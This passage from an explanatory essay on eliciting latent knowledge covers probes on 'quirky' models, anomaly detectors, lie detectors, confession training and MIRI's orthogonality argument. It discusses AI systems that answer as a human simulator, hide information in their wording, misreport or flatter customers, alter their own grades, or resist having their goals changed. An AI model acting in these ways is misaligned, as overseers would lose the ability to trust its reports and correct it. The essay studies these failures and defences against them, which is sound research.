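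| Task (Bob's hard questions) | Gap recovered, best labelled probe | Gap recovered, CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92% | 93% |
| Multiplication | 88% | 72% |
| Implies or contradicts | 86% | 35% |
| Addition | 81% | 73% |
| Subtraction | 49% | 59% |
| Science questions | 40% | 28% |
| Average over data sets | 75% | 54% |

The average covers eleven data sets. The models had barely learned Bob's mistakes on two that the table omits, so there was almost no gap to recover and the percentages for those two mean little.

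The truth could be read from the activations on Bob's prompts almost as clearly as from those on Alice's. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels recovered 98 per cent of the gap on new questions. Most of what the other probes missed was therefore present in the activations, but it was hard to find the right direction using only Alice's easy questions.

#### Which layer to read

For Alice, the correct answer is also what the model is about to output, so a probe trained on her labels could follow either one when the name changes to Bob. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on the later layers sometimes followed the output. This makes sense if the network first works out an answer and then adapts it to the named character.

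Someone using this method would have to choose a layer without seeing any of Bob's correct answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer at which the probe achieves 95 per cent of its best margin over chance on the kind of questions it was trained on. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its margin over the chance level of 0.50 is 0.40, so they use the first layer to reach 0.88.

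CCS was less accurate overall but rarely followed the output. It needs no labels, so it can also train on hard questions. This is supposed to be an advantage, but when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, the share it recovered fell from 54 to 15 per cent. They suggest that CCS is useful because of an inductive bias towards knowledge that doesn't depend on the character, and that a labelled method with the same bias might do better than either.

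#### Would a human simulator pass this test?

The quirky models show that a network can keep accurate information that its output contradicts, and that labels for easy questions can be enough to train a probe to find much of it. This is good evidence against the worry that a probe will just repeat the output. But Bob doesn't label the probe's training data. Alice's labels are right, and a careful person would agree with them even on the hard questions, since anyone can add two large numbers given time. A probe that read what a careful person would say would therefore have done as well as one that read the truth. To tell these two probes apart, experimenters would need a fact that the network uses in its predictions but that everyone described in its training data gets wrong.

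The way the experimenters planted the errors probably helped the probes as well. They used LoRA, which makes a limited change to the network's weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the probes recovered less of the gap. Light fine-tuning may add Bob's mistake on top of a calculation the network already did, but long training for the approval of mistaken judges could change the calculation itself.

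### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids translating what the network represents. Suppose the SmartVault's owner has collected many cases in which the forecast shows the diamond and she is sure that the diamond is there. In all of them, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because it represents a diamond in front of a working camera. The search then proposes a new plan whose forecast looks the same. The detector checks whether the predictor produced this forecast in the usual way. If the picture comes from a painted screen, the forecast depends on different parts of the latent state *z*, and the detector raises an alarm.

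The owner doesn't need to know what those parts represent. The transistor attack that no person could understand would set off the alarm just as the screen would, as long as the predictor uses unusual internal computations to forecast its effect. A human simulator can't hide the attack by giving a reassuring answer, because the detector doesn't use its answers.

The owner has to supply the trusted set, and her errors there still matter. If it includes a few thefts in which a screen fooled her, a forecast caused by a screen is no longer unusual. False alarms are also possible, because new methods of protecting the diamond are unusual too. A vault that stops a thief with a trap it has never used before may set off the alarm, and an owner who rejected every such plan would lose most of the benefit of having a capable AI.

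#### A statistical version

Mallen and colleagues tested a simple detector on their quirky models. For each question, they collected the outputs of probes at every layer. They calculated the average of these outputs on Alice's easy questions and how the outputs usually vary together, then measured how far each new question's outputs departed from that pattern.

A two-layer example shows why the joint pattern matters. Suppose the middle-layer and late-layer scores each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted questions, with a correlation of 0.9. For scores *x* and *y*, the measure they used (the Mahalanobis distance) is then

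√[(*x*² + *y*² − 1.8*xy*) / 0.19]

If both scores are 1, the distance is about 1.0. If the middle layer's score is 1 and the late layer's is −1, the distance is about 4.5, although neither score is unusual by itself. Bob's questions should produce such mismatches, since the middle layers follow the truth and the late layers may follow his mistake.

The detector had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions without earlier examples of either. Its average AUROC was 0.94 with the labelled probes, and the best version reached 0.95. It seems to have responded to more than the name, because it was close to perfect on almost all the data sets where the models behaved clearly differently for Bob and less reliable on the three where they didn't. A detector that responded only to the name should have done equally well on all of them. But the model was following Bob's faulty rule in every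 unusual case, even where the rule happened to give the right answer, so the quirky models don't test whether such a detector would avoid flagging an unusual but honest defence.

#### ARC's version

ARC wants a detector that compares explanations, because activations can look unusual for many unimportant reasons. The idea goes back to the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021, which was to examine why a reporter is consistent. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11, and the predictor and reporter together satisfy this expectation. Running the whole model on many inputs could confirm this but would not show why it holds. A much shorter explanation might be that one neuron represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes, another represents its presence at 11, and a large weight connects them.

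Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to use such explanations. Trainers could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or an explanation that depends on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter. They could also treat the explanation as evidence that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter has matched up their concepts correctly. They would estimate how much more likely they would be to find this explanation if that hypothesis were true than if the reporter were random, and accept the reporter if the ratio outweighed the hypothesis's initial improbability.

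For anomaly detection, the explanation would cover why the diamond looks safe in the trusted cases, and the detector would check whether it also accounts for a new case. With a painted screen, the explanation would fail because the picture would no longer depend on the diamond having stayed in place.

This version depends on a general method for finding explanations, which ARC was still looking for in 2026. Christiano thinks finding an explanation may well be much harder than training the network. If so, even a correct account of anomaly detection could require too much compute to use on the largest models. Mallen and colleagues' simple detector needs little compute, but it relies on probes to determine which differences count.

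### Lie detectors, descriptions and admissions

Recent work on lie detection has better test data than the first truth probes had, but the labels still depend on what experimenters can establish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of four openly available language models, using transcripts from the Liars' Bench data set. A training reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. The larger probes use activations from several layers of the network, averaged over the whole reply.

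All the lies in this training set follow an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to recognise a model obeying such an instruction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* therefore also tests the probes on three kinds of lying they weren't trained on. In the first, a user reveals a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer to a question. In the second, the model responds to a harmful purpose by choosing a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In the third, the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Not every model has data for all three, which limits comparisons between models.

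In these cases, an answer is labeled a lie when it differs from the model's other answers or from its established self-description. This is a sensible standard for lies, and it avoids calling an ignorant model dishonest. But a consistent human simulator never meets this standard. It would say that the diamond is safe under every instruction except an instruction to deceive, and a probe trained on such labels would have learned that this answer is honest. A lie detector might catch the SmartVault's reporter if it was a translator that sometimes lied, but if training had produced a human simulator, there might be no lie to detect.

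The same question about labels applies to a language model trained to describe another network's activations in words. Such a reporter could mention a screen that nobody had thought to ask about, which a probe for "the diamond is safe" can't do. To train it, someone has to supply correct descriptions or a way of scoring them. If the descriptions come from the text that produced the activations, they cover what a reader of that text could have said. The model could match them all by guessing the text from the activations and describing it as a reader would. Its descriptions of hidden facts would have to come from generalisation, like the answers that a reporter trained on easy cases gives on hard ones.

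One could score a description by whether another model can reconstruct the activations from it. This rewards the description for carrying information that no person supplied, but the describing model could hide that information in its wording, as could the reporters in ARC's 2022 prize that had to be useful to a second AI.

The same problem arises when training a model to admit its own faults. Suppose a model writes a program and must then say whether it took a forbidden shortcut, and trainers reward it when its answer matches what a reviewer finds. If the reviewer detects 80 of every 100 shortcuts, a model that imitates the reviewer and admits only those 80 gets a perfect score, while one that admits all 100 loses 20 points for true confessions that the reviewer marks as false. If trainers instead plant the 100 shortcuts themselves and grade against a record of them, only the model that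 admits all 100 gets a perfect score.

Planted faults are therefore better evidence than discovered ones, for the same reason that labels from the operator who staged an attack are better than labels from an observer. But like staged attacks, planted faults are limited to what people can think of. A model trained to admit every planted shortcut might still learn to admit only the shortcuts its trainers would recognise.

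Admissions could work better than this suggests if the reward for admitting is separate from the reward for the task. In *Machine Bullshit*'s simulated shop, the assistant was rewarded for pleasing the customer, so it had a reason to claim a feature that the product lacked. If confessing doesn't reduce a model's task reward, the model no longer has that incentive to hide faults it knows about, but it still isn't trained to count something as a fault when no reviewer ever would.

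### When a network counts as knowing something

All of these methods assume that the network contains knowledge. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs that together would make a strong case that a model gave answer A although it knew that A′ was better. Some signs concern the question, which must be plainly about some fact Z in the outside world. A and A′ must be very different answers, and people must roughly understand the effects of Z that they can observe. The model must also understand how people talk about Z well enough to answer correctly where people could check.

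The other signs concern the model's computation. Z must matter for the task the model was trained on, so that the best output would be different if Z were different. Some feature of the computation must be reliably correlated with Z, and this correlation must be part of why the model has a low loss. Finally, in the case at hand, that same feature must make the model's output do better than it would if A were the true answer.

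A successful probe establishes only a correlation. Even if the probe is highly accurate, the information might be a by-product that the network never uses. Mallen and colleagues altered activations along the directions their probes had found and measured the effect on the output. The directions found by subtracting the average "false" activations from the average "true" ones had a far larger effect than those found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe to labels. Yet logistic regression on contrast pairs was the most accurate method on Bob's hard questions.

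The quirky models also include a hard case for the criteria. To give Bob's answer to an addition problem, the model must work out the true sum and change its first digit, so computing the truth helps it even when its output is false. But it can give Bob's answer about two sentences just by looking for a word like "not". Its loss doesn't depend on whether one sentence really implies the other, so the last of ARC's signs is missing. The best probe still recovered 86 per cent of the gap on the sentences, compared with 81 per cent on addition. It seems natural to say that the model knows the answer in both cases. Christiano and colleagues can accept this, because they don't claim that the signs are necessary, and they leave disputed cases to human judgement.

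#### Consistency is not enough

Philosophers have disputed whether language models know or believe anything, and how one could tell. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined both the experiments and the concepts. They found, as Farquhar and colleagues report, that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that the consistency of knowledge alone can't guarantee that a method has identified the truth.

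The argument is logically strong. Adding more coherence rules, such as that "A and B" is never more probable than A, would exclude the banana and the shed. But no such rule would exclude the beliefs of a sensible person who is wrong about the diamond, because those beliefs are coherent too.

One reply is that a network may regularly represent only a few coherent sets of beliefs, such as its own best estimate and what people generally think. Researchers could then list these candidates and identify each one. A single question with a known answer might be enough, if the candidates disagree on it. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a network predict text from the internet. Even with a short list, the network's best estimate would have to be on it, and researchers would need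 a question that they can answer but that people generally get wrong.

Another reply, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that it doesn't matter whether a language model really believes anything. Something in its weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions, and they want access to that. This is close to ARC's criteria, and it works well for the SmartVault, where the predictor couldn't forecast the footage without representing the screen. It works less well for a model of human text, because an accurate picture of what people believe also makes predictions succeed, and may do so better than the truth on subjects where everyone is mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that no well-defined procedure yet exists for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows.

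## Whether this is a gap between knowing and caring

An old worry about AI is that a system could understand what people want and still not act on it. The human simulator resembles such a system, but the argument for that worry is about an agent's goals, and a human simulator needn't have any. How far the resemblance goes depends on how much of the argument applies without goals.

### The older argument

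A superintelligent machine could understand exactly what someone meant and still choose its actions by some other standard. Early versions of the argument were aimed at people who overlooked this possibility and expected intelligence to solve the problem by itself. They reasoned that a superintelligent machine asked to fulfil someone's values couldn't cause a disaster, because it would be smart enough to understand the request and powerful enough to carry it out, and nobody had set out to build a machine that hates people.

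Telling a machine to work out what its makers really mean, and to do that, doesn't ensure that it will. The makers have to build this instruction into an early version that doesn't yet understand much, so they must rely on their own imperfect account of what they mean. The machine may later understand where that account is wrong, but by then its choices already depend on it, and understanding the fault gives the machine no reason to correct it.

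Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give a more general argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary separately. For example, a man who has to make and sell tiny titanium cubes to feed his family can work out how to make them efficiently, however boring he finds them. Another mind could do the same calculations and have them connected directly to its actions, so that it made cubes for no further reason.

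If such a machine were intelligent enough, it could "ace a written exam on ethics" by calculating which option was the most moral. But it would act on whichever option produced the most cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alien that could learn to calculate which jokes people find funny without finding any of them funny.

The thesis is only about which minds are possible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats how hard it is to build an AI with a particular goal as a separate question, and argues that gradient descent tends to produce complicated preferences that nobody intended.

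MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI, similarly warns that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. It divides the task of directing an AI into outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for training to aim at, and inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the AI at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental difficulty and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured one simple thing, reproductive success, but people ended up wanting things that merely used to go with it, such as sweet and fatty food.

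### What language models changed

Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. He agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His argument concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI's private understanding doesn't provide such a function, because the AI might lie or say nothing.

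An old example from Yudkowsky shows why this function seemed hard to write. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre. The wish doesn't specify that she should survive, or that she should avoid terrible burns, and a complete list of such conditions would be very long. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the enchanted broom that floods Mickey Mouse's room when told to fill a cauldron, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI.

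GPT-4 usually follows the intended meaning of an instruction and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett therefore expects that language models will soon be able to judge whether an outcome is good about as reliably as an ordinary person. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. He thinks MIRI expected it to be hard both to write a function that measures how good an outcome is and to get an AI to pursue it, and that language models have made the first part easier.

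Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thinks accurate prediction is straightforward in theory, but shaping what an AI prefers is hard. Predicting human approval is close to what a human simulator does. If he is right, a generally capable AI would be able to simulate a labeller without special training.

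Another reply was that having something to consult doesn't solve much, since a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Barnett's defenders objected that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and use the same representation of the situation. The SmartVault's reporter has this advantage because it reads the predictor's latent state *z*. The person on the phone is more like the labeller, who knows only what reaches her. But a reporter with full access to *z* can still answer as the labeller would, so this access makes true answers possible but doesn't guarantee them.

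Some participants doubted that the distinction between predicting preferences and having them was clear enough to use. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts what people prefer. Another thought current models do care about people's preferences, but wasn't sure they would still care under heavy optimisation and in new situations where pleasing people differs from helping them. The participants didn't agree on a test. ELK supplies one for the narrower question of whether a model answers truthfully, which is to change the fact while keeping what the labeller sees fixed, and check whether the answer changes.

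Language models also weaken the point about timing. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that training on human text requires a model to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. It grants that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them. But developers no longer have to choose an objective years before the model has the relevant understanding. In ELK too, the predictor can already represent the theft when reporter training begins, but the trainers can't refer to that representation when they grade an answer.

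### The argument without a goal

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who fear disaster from AI have no standard argument for others to answer. The version of the argument that applies to ELK can be stated briefly. Let *F* be a fact such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

1. The predictor represents *F*, because doing so generally improves its forecasts.
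2. In some cases, *F* could be different without changing the labeller's judgement.
3. The loss depends only on the labeller's judgement and the reporter's answer.
4. In those cases, therefore, the loss can't favour a reporter whose answer changes with *F* over one whose answer doesn't.
5. Nothing else in the training reliably favours the reporter whose answer changes with *F*.
6. Training can therefore produce a system that represents *F* but gives the same answer whether *F* is true or false, as long as the labeller's judgement is the same.

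None of these steps refers to a goal. "Knowing" now means representing *F*, and "caring" means that the answer depends on *F*. This makes the argument easier to test than the old one, but this sense of "caring" is much weaker than the one we use for people.

The fourth step follows from the second and third by the equal-loss derivation, and the painted screen is a clear example of the second. The first depends on what counts as knowledge in a network, and could fail for a fact that never affects the footage. The fifth is the easiest to dispute. A training procedure might have an inductive bias towards the translator, and many of Burns and colleagues' student models were more accurate than the supervisors that labelled their data. Someone who expects ELK to be easy should deny the fifth step and explain why they expect this bias to persist when people label the data.

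The sixth step describes the extreme case, in which the answer doesn't depend on *F* at all. Real models' answers can depend partly on *F*, as those of Liang and colleagues' shop assistant did after feedback training.

### Whether the simulator wants anything

One objection is that talk of caring misdescribes the failure. A human simulator reasons from the footage much as a person would, without using what else the predictor has inferred, and it has no desire to look good to anybody. Training has taught it to answer questions that people can answer. On harder questions it has no way of finding the truth, even if we imagine it to be honest. On this view, trainers need a reporter structured to translate the predictor's state, which may be more complicated to learn than independent reasoning.

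Without the predictor, a model trained directly on questions with correct human answers might learn to predict what people think, or it might learn to work out the answer. Working out the answer seems at least as simple, since predicting people's conclusions requires the same reasoning plus the extra step of attributing it to them. But either way, the model couldn't answer a question beyond human reasoning. The name "human simulator" can also mislead, because a reporter might reason in its own concepts and still match every label.

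Most of this is compatible with the argument, which isn't about what a reporter wants. But the failure isn't always a lack of ability. The model without a predictor lacks information about the hard cases, whereas the SmartVault's reporter receives that information in *z*, and training determines how it affects the answer. If translation is complicated and the labels are clean, the reporter may never learn to translate, and the structural diagnosis fits well. If the labels contain mistakes, training penalises correct translations and can weaken an ability the reporter already had. Something like this happened to the shop assistant, which had the facts in its prompt.

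Experimenters could test which diagnosis fits a given reporter by training it a little further. If the reporter misses hidden thefts, they could train it on a few correctly labeled examples, using thefts they arranged themselves so that they know the right labels. If it soon reports many other kinds of hidden theft, it probably already had most of the ability to translate. If it needs as many examples as an untrained reporter, it probably never learned to translate.

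### One system or two

The machine in the old argument understands what people want but acts on something else. In ARC's design, the predictor represents the theft, but a separate reporter answers the questions and may never have represented the theft itself. Similarly, a hospital receptionist who hasn't seen a patient's result isn't indifferent to the truth if she tells the patient that everything is fine, even though the laboratory has the result. No one in the hospital has to both know the result and not care about it, and the same might be true in the vault example.

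The comparison would be closer if the receptionist had the result open on her screen, because the reporter is a branch of the predictor's own network and receives *z* as an input. The engineers chose where the predictor ends and the reporter begins. The owner relies on the whole system, and she faces the same danger if its forecast depends on the theft but its answer doesn't.

A language model uses the same parameters to predict text and answer questions, so the objection seems not to apply to it. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models had the gap within one network, since they could represent the truth and output Bob's mistake in the same computation.

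One commenter on Barnett's post saw no clear line between what a model predicts and what it prefers. Developers often start a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it may well contain everything the language model knows, but its later training determines which parts of that knowledge affect its scores. If people approved of incorrect programs during that training, the reward model could represent a bug in great detail and still score the buggy program highly.

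The objection still has some force when the network doesn't compute the fact as it answers. Suppose a language model has to predict the output of a program's tests, and it represents a bug in the program because the bug changes the output. Later a customer asks whether the program works, and the model gives a reassuring reply of the kind people usually approve, without analysing the program at all. We might say that the model could have known about the bug, but it is less clear that it did. Researchers could investigate by applying the same probe during both tasks. If the probe detects the bug only during prediction, then the model's knowledge of the bug is still separate from its answer, even though one network does both jobs.

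### Missing evidence and missing understanding

Another objection is that ELK treats two problems as one. When a thief hides behind a painted screen, the labeller lacks evidence, and she would understand the theft if she could look behind the screen. But when an attack exploits some obscure property of transistors, she could examine a record of every voltage in the computer and still not understand how the attack worked. More sensors would help with the first problem and better explanations with the second, so it may be unhelpful to describe both as knowledge without care.

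Existing experiments tend to study either missing evidence or missing understanding. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the customer understands what 5G support is but can't see the assistant's table. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the judges could see the whole program, but many couldn't follow it well enough in ten minutes to find the error. A result about missing evidence may therefore not carry over to missing understanding.

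In the SmartVault, it is hard to separate what the labeller doesn't understand from what she can't see. She and the predictor both have the earlier footage and the planned actions, so the predictor's advantage comes mainly from what it has learned about the consequences of such actions. If she understood those consequences equally well, she could infer that the screen was there and label the theft correctly. She could also label it correctly without understanding the actions if she could look behind the screen.

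This is why the second step of the argument refers to the labeller's judgement, which can stay the same for either reason. But the distinction matters for the first step, because it affects how confident we can be that the predictor represents the fact.

| What the labeller lacks | Example | What would help her | Does the predictor represent the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A painted screen | A look behind it | Probably, in terms close to hers |
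| Understanding | A transistor attack | An explanation, or a separate look at the pedestal | Probably, in terms that need translating |
| A clear question | Whether a chair rebuilt piece by piece is the same chair | A decision about what she means | There may be no definite fact to represent |

The comparison with knowing and caring works best in the first row. In the second, it works only if a correct translation exists, which is less certain when the predictor's concepts differ greatly from ours. In the third, the question has no definite answer yet, so there is no truth that the reply could fail to depend on. ARC avoids such cases by restricting ELK to plain questions.

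### Facts and values

The old argument is about what people want, whereas the vault's owner only asks where her diamond is. A direct translator could give her true answers about every theft without containing anything about her values. It could even be part of a system whose goal is to turn the vault into titanium cubes, and it would report that goal if she asked.

A possible reply is that what people want is also a matter of fact, and a model that predicts people well probably represents it. Developers could then elicit what the model knows about human wants, use it to score possible outcomes, and train an agent to achieve high scores. A capable agent will already represent human values, since it needs to predict what people do. This plan would add a second representation that could direct the agent's actions.

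Each stage has its own difficulty. What humans want may be too inconsistent to form a single answer, or a model may predict most behaviour from habits without representing values. The model could also report what people would approve of instead of what they want. If someone asks an AI to preserve an old tree and the AI substitutes a convincing papier-mâché copy, their approval shows only that the copy looks right to them. So the first stage repeats the ELK problem with a much vaguer question.

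The third stage can fail even with the right score. Suppose an agent in a computer game gets points for collecting a coin, and in training the coin always lies at the far end of the level. The agent may learn to run to the far end, and keep doing so after the designers move the coin. Further training could correct this in a game, but might come too late for an agent able to cause a catastrophe. This is MIRI's inner alignment problem, which eliciting knowledge does not address.

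Yudkowsky and Soares think a plan of this kind could work in principle. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, they argue that it should eventually be possible to build an AI that understands what "do what we mean" involves and is motivated to do exactly that. Developers would then not have to list and weight every human preference. They would still have to convey the right idea of humanity and of what people are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is even more important that the AI let people correct their mistakes. They call the proposal "alchemy" compared with a robust technical solution, and don't expect current training methods to achieve it.

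A simpler connection between facts and values doesn't require the model to report anyone's wants. Let *V* be a function that scores descriptions of outcomes exactly as people would want. In the notation used earlier, with T and H now giving full descriptions instead of single answers, the vault could rate a plan in two ways:

*V*(T(*z*)) or *V*(H(*o*))

The function *V* is the same in both, but a plan that hides a theft gets a low score with T and a high one with H. Barnett's evidence from GPT-4 is about *V*. A language model might rank a mother's safe rescue above every other outcome and still approve a terrible plan if its description of the rescue came from footage of an actor playing the mother. Judging plans well therefore requires both *V* and a solution to ELK, because neither can replace the other, however good it is.

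### Misspecification and reward-seeking

This can be described as ordinary misspecification when the labels contain mistakes, because the trainers wanted true answers but wrote a loss that measures agreement with a person. With clean labels, the loss is right in every training case and the translator minimises it too, so the trainers have specified too little rather than something wrong. The difficulty remains in either case. Designers can often repair a misspecified objective by noticing the bad result and adding the condition they forgot, but the vault's owner already knows that the diamond must really be there. She can't express this in a loss that depends only on what people can judge, and she may never notice the bad result. Calling the problem misspecification also leaves out the one encouraging feature of her situation: the system already contains the missing information, and a different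 training method might bring it out.

The argument also does not assume a policy that seeks reward, meaning one that represents the reward and chooses its outputs to increase it. Gradient descent can produce a human simulator that contains no representation of reward. A spelling checker trained on a dictionary with systematic misprints will mark the correct spellings as errors, although it represents nothing about dictionaries or approval. A human simulator could likewise keep giving the human answer long after training, when nobody is grading it. A reward-seeking policy might give the same answers in training and then change them, for example if it found a way to alter its grades. Such a policy would be a further danger and would require different tests to detect.

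### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

In both arguments, making a representation more accurate doesn't make behaviour depend on it. A more powerful predictor may represent hidden thefts more reliably, but it may also predict the labeller more reliably, and neither improvement makes the loss favour the truthful answer. Expecting the vault's AI to tell the owner the truth once it is clever enough is the same mistake as expecting a superintelligence to become kind once it understands kindness.

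The ELK problem would largely disappear with perfectly informed labellers, but MIRI doubts that even an exact objective would put the intended goal into an AI. It describes current machine learning as concerned with observable behaviour that "you can run a loss function over", and expects systems trained this way to acquire goals that only roughly match the target. Solving ELK would do little to address this worry.

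The old argument also implies that an AI will resist being changed. According to MIRI, an AI that pursues a goal will treat attempts to change that goal as obstacles, since it is less likely to achieve the goal if people replace it with another. A human simulator has no such motive. If its owner finds out what it is, she can retrain it or discard it. It becomes dangerous when she doesn't find out and uses its answers to choose plans. ELK therefore gives much less support than the old argument to forecasts that an AI will fight its makers.

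In exchange, the ELK version assumes less. It applies to systems that have no goals and to systems well below superintelligence, so people who doubt that language models want anything can reject the old argument and still have to answer this one. It is also easier to test. The orthogonality thesis is that a certain kind of mind is possible, so a well-behaved language model doesn't count against it. The fifth step of the ELK argument is a claim about what particular training methods favour, and researchers could refute it for a given method by showing that it reliably produces reporters that answer correctly where their labellers would be wrong.
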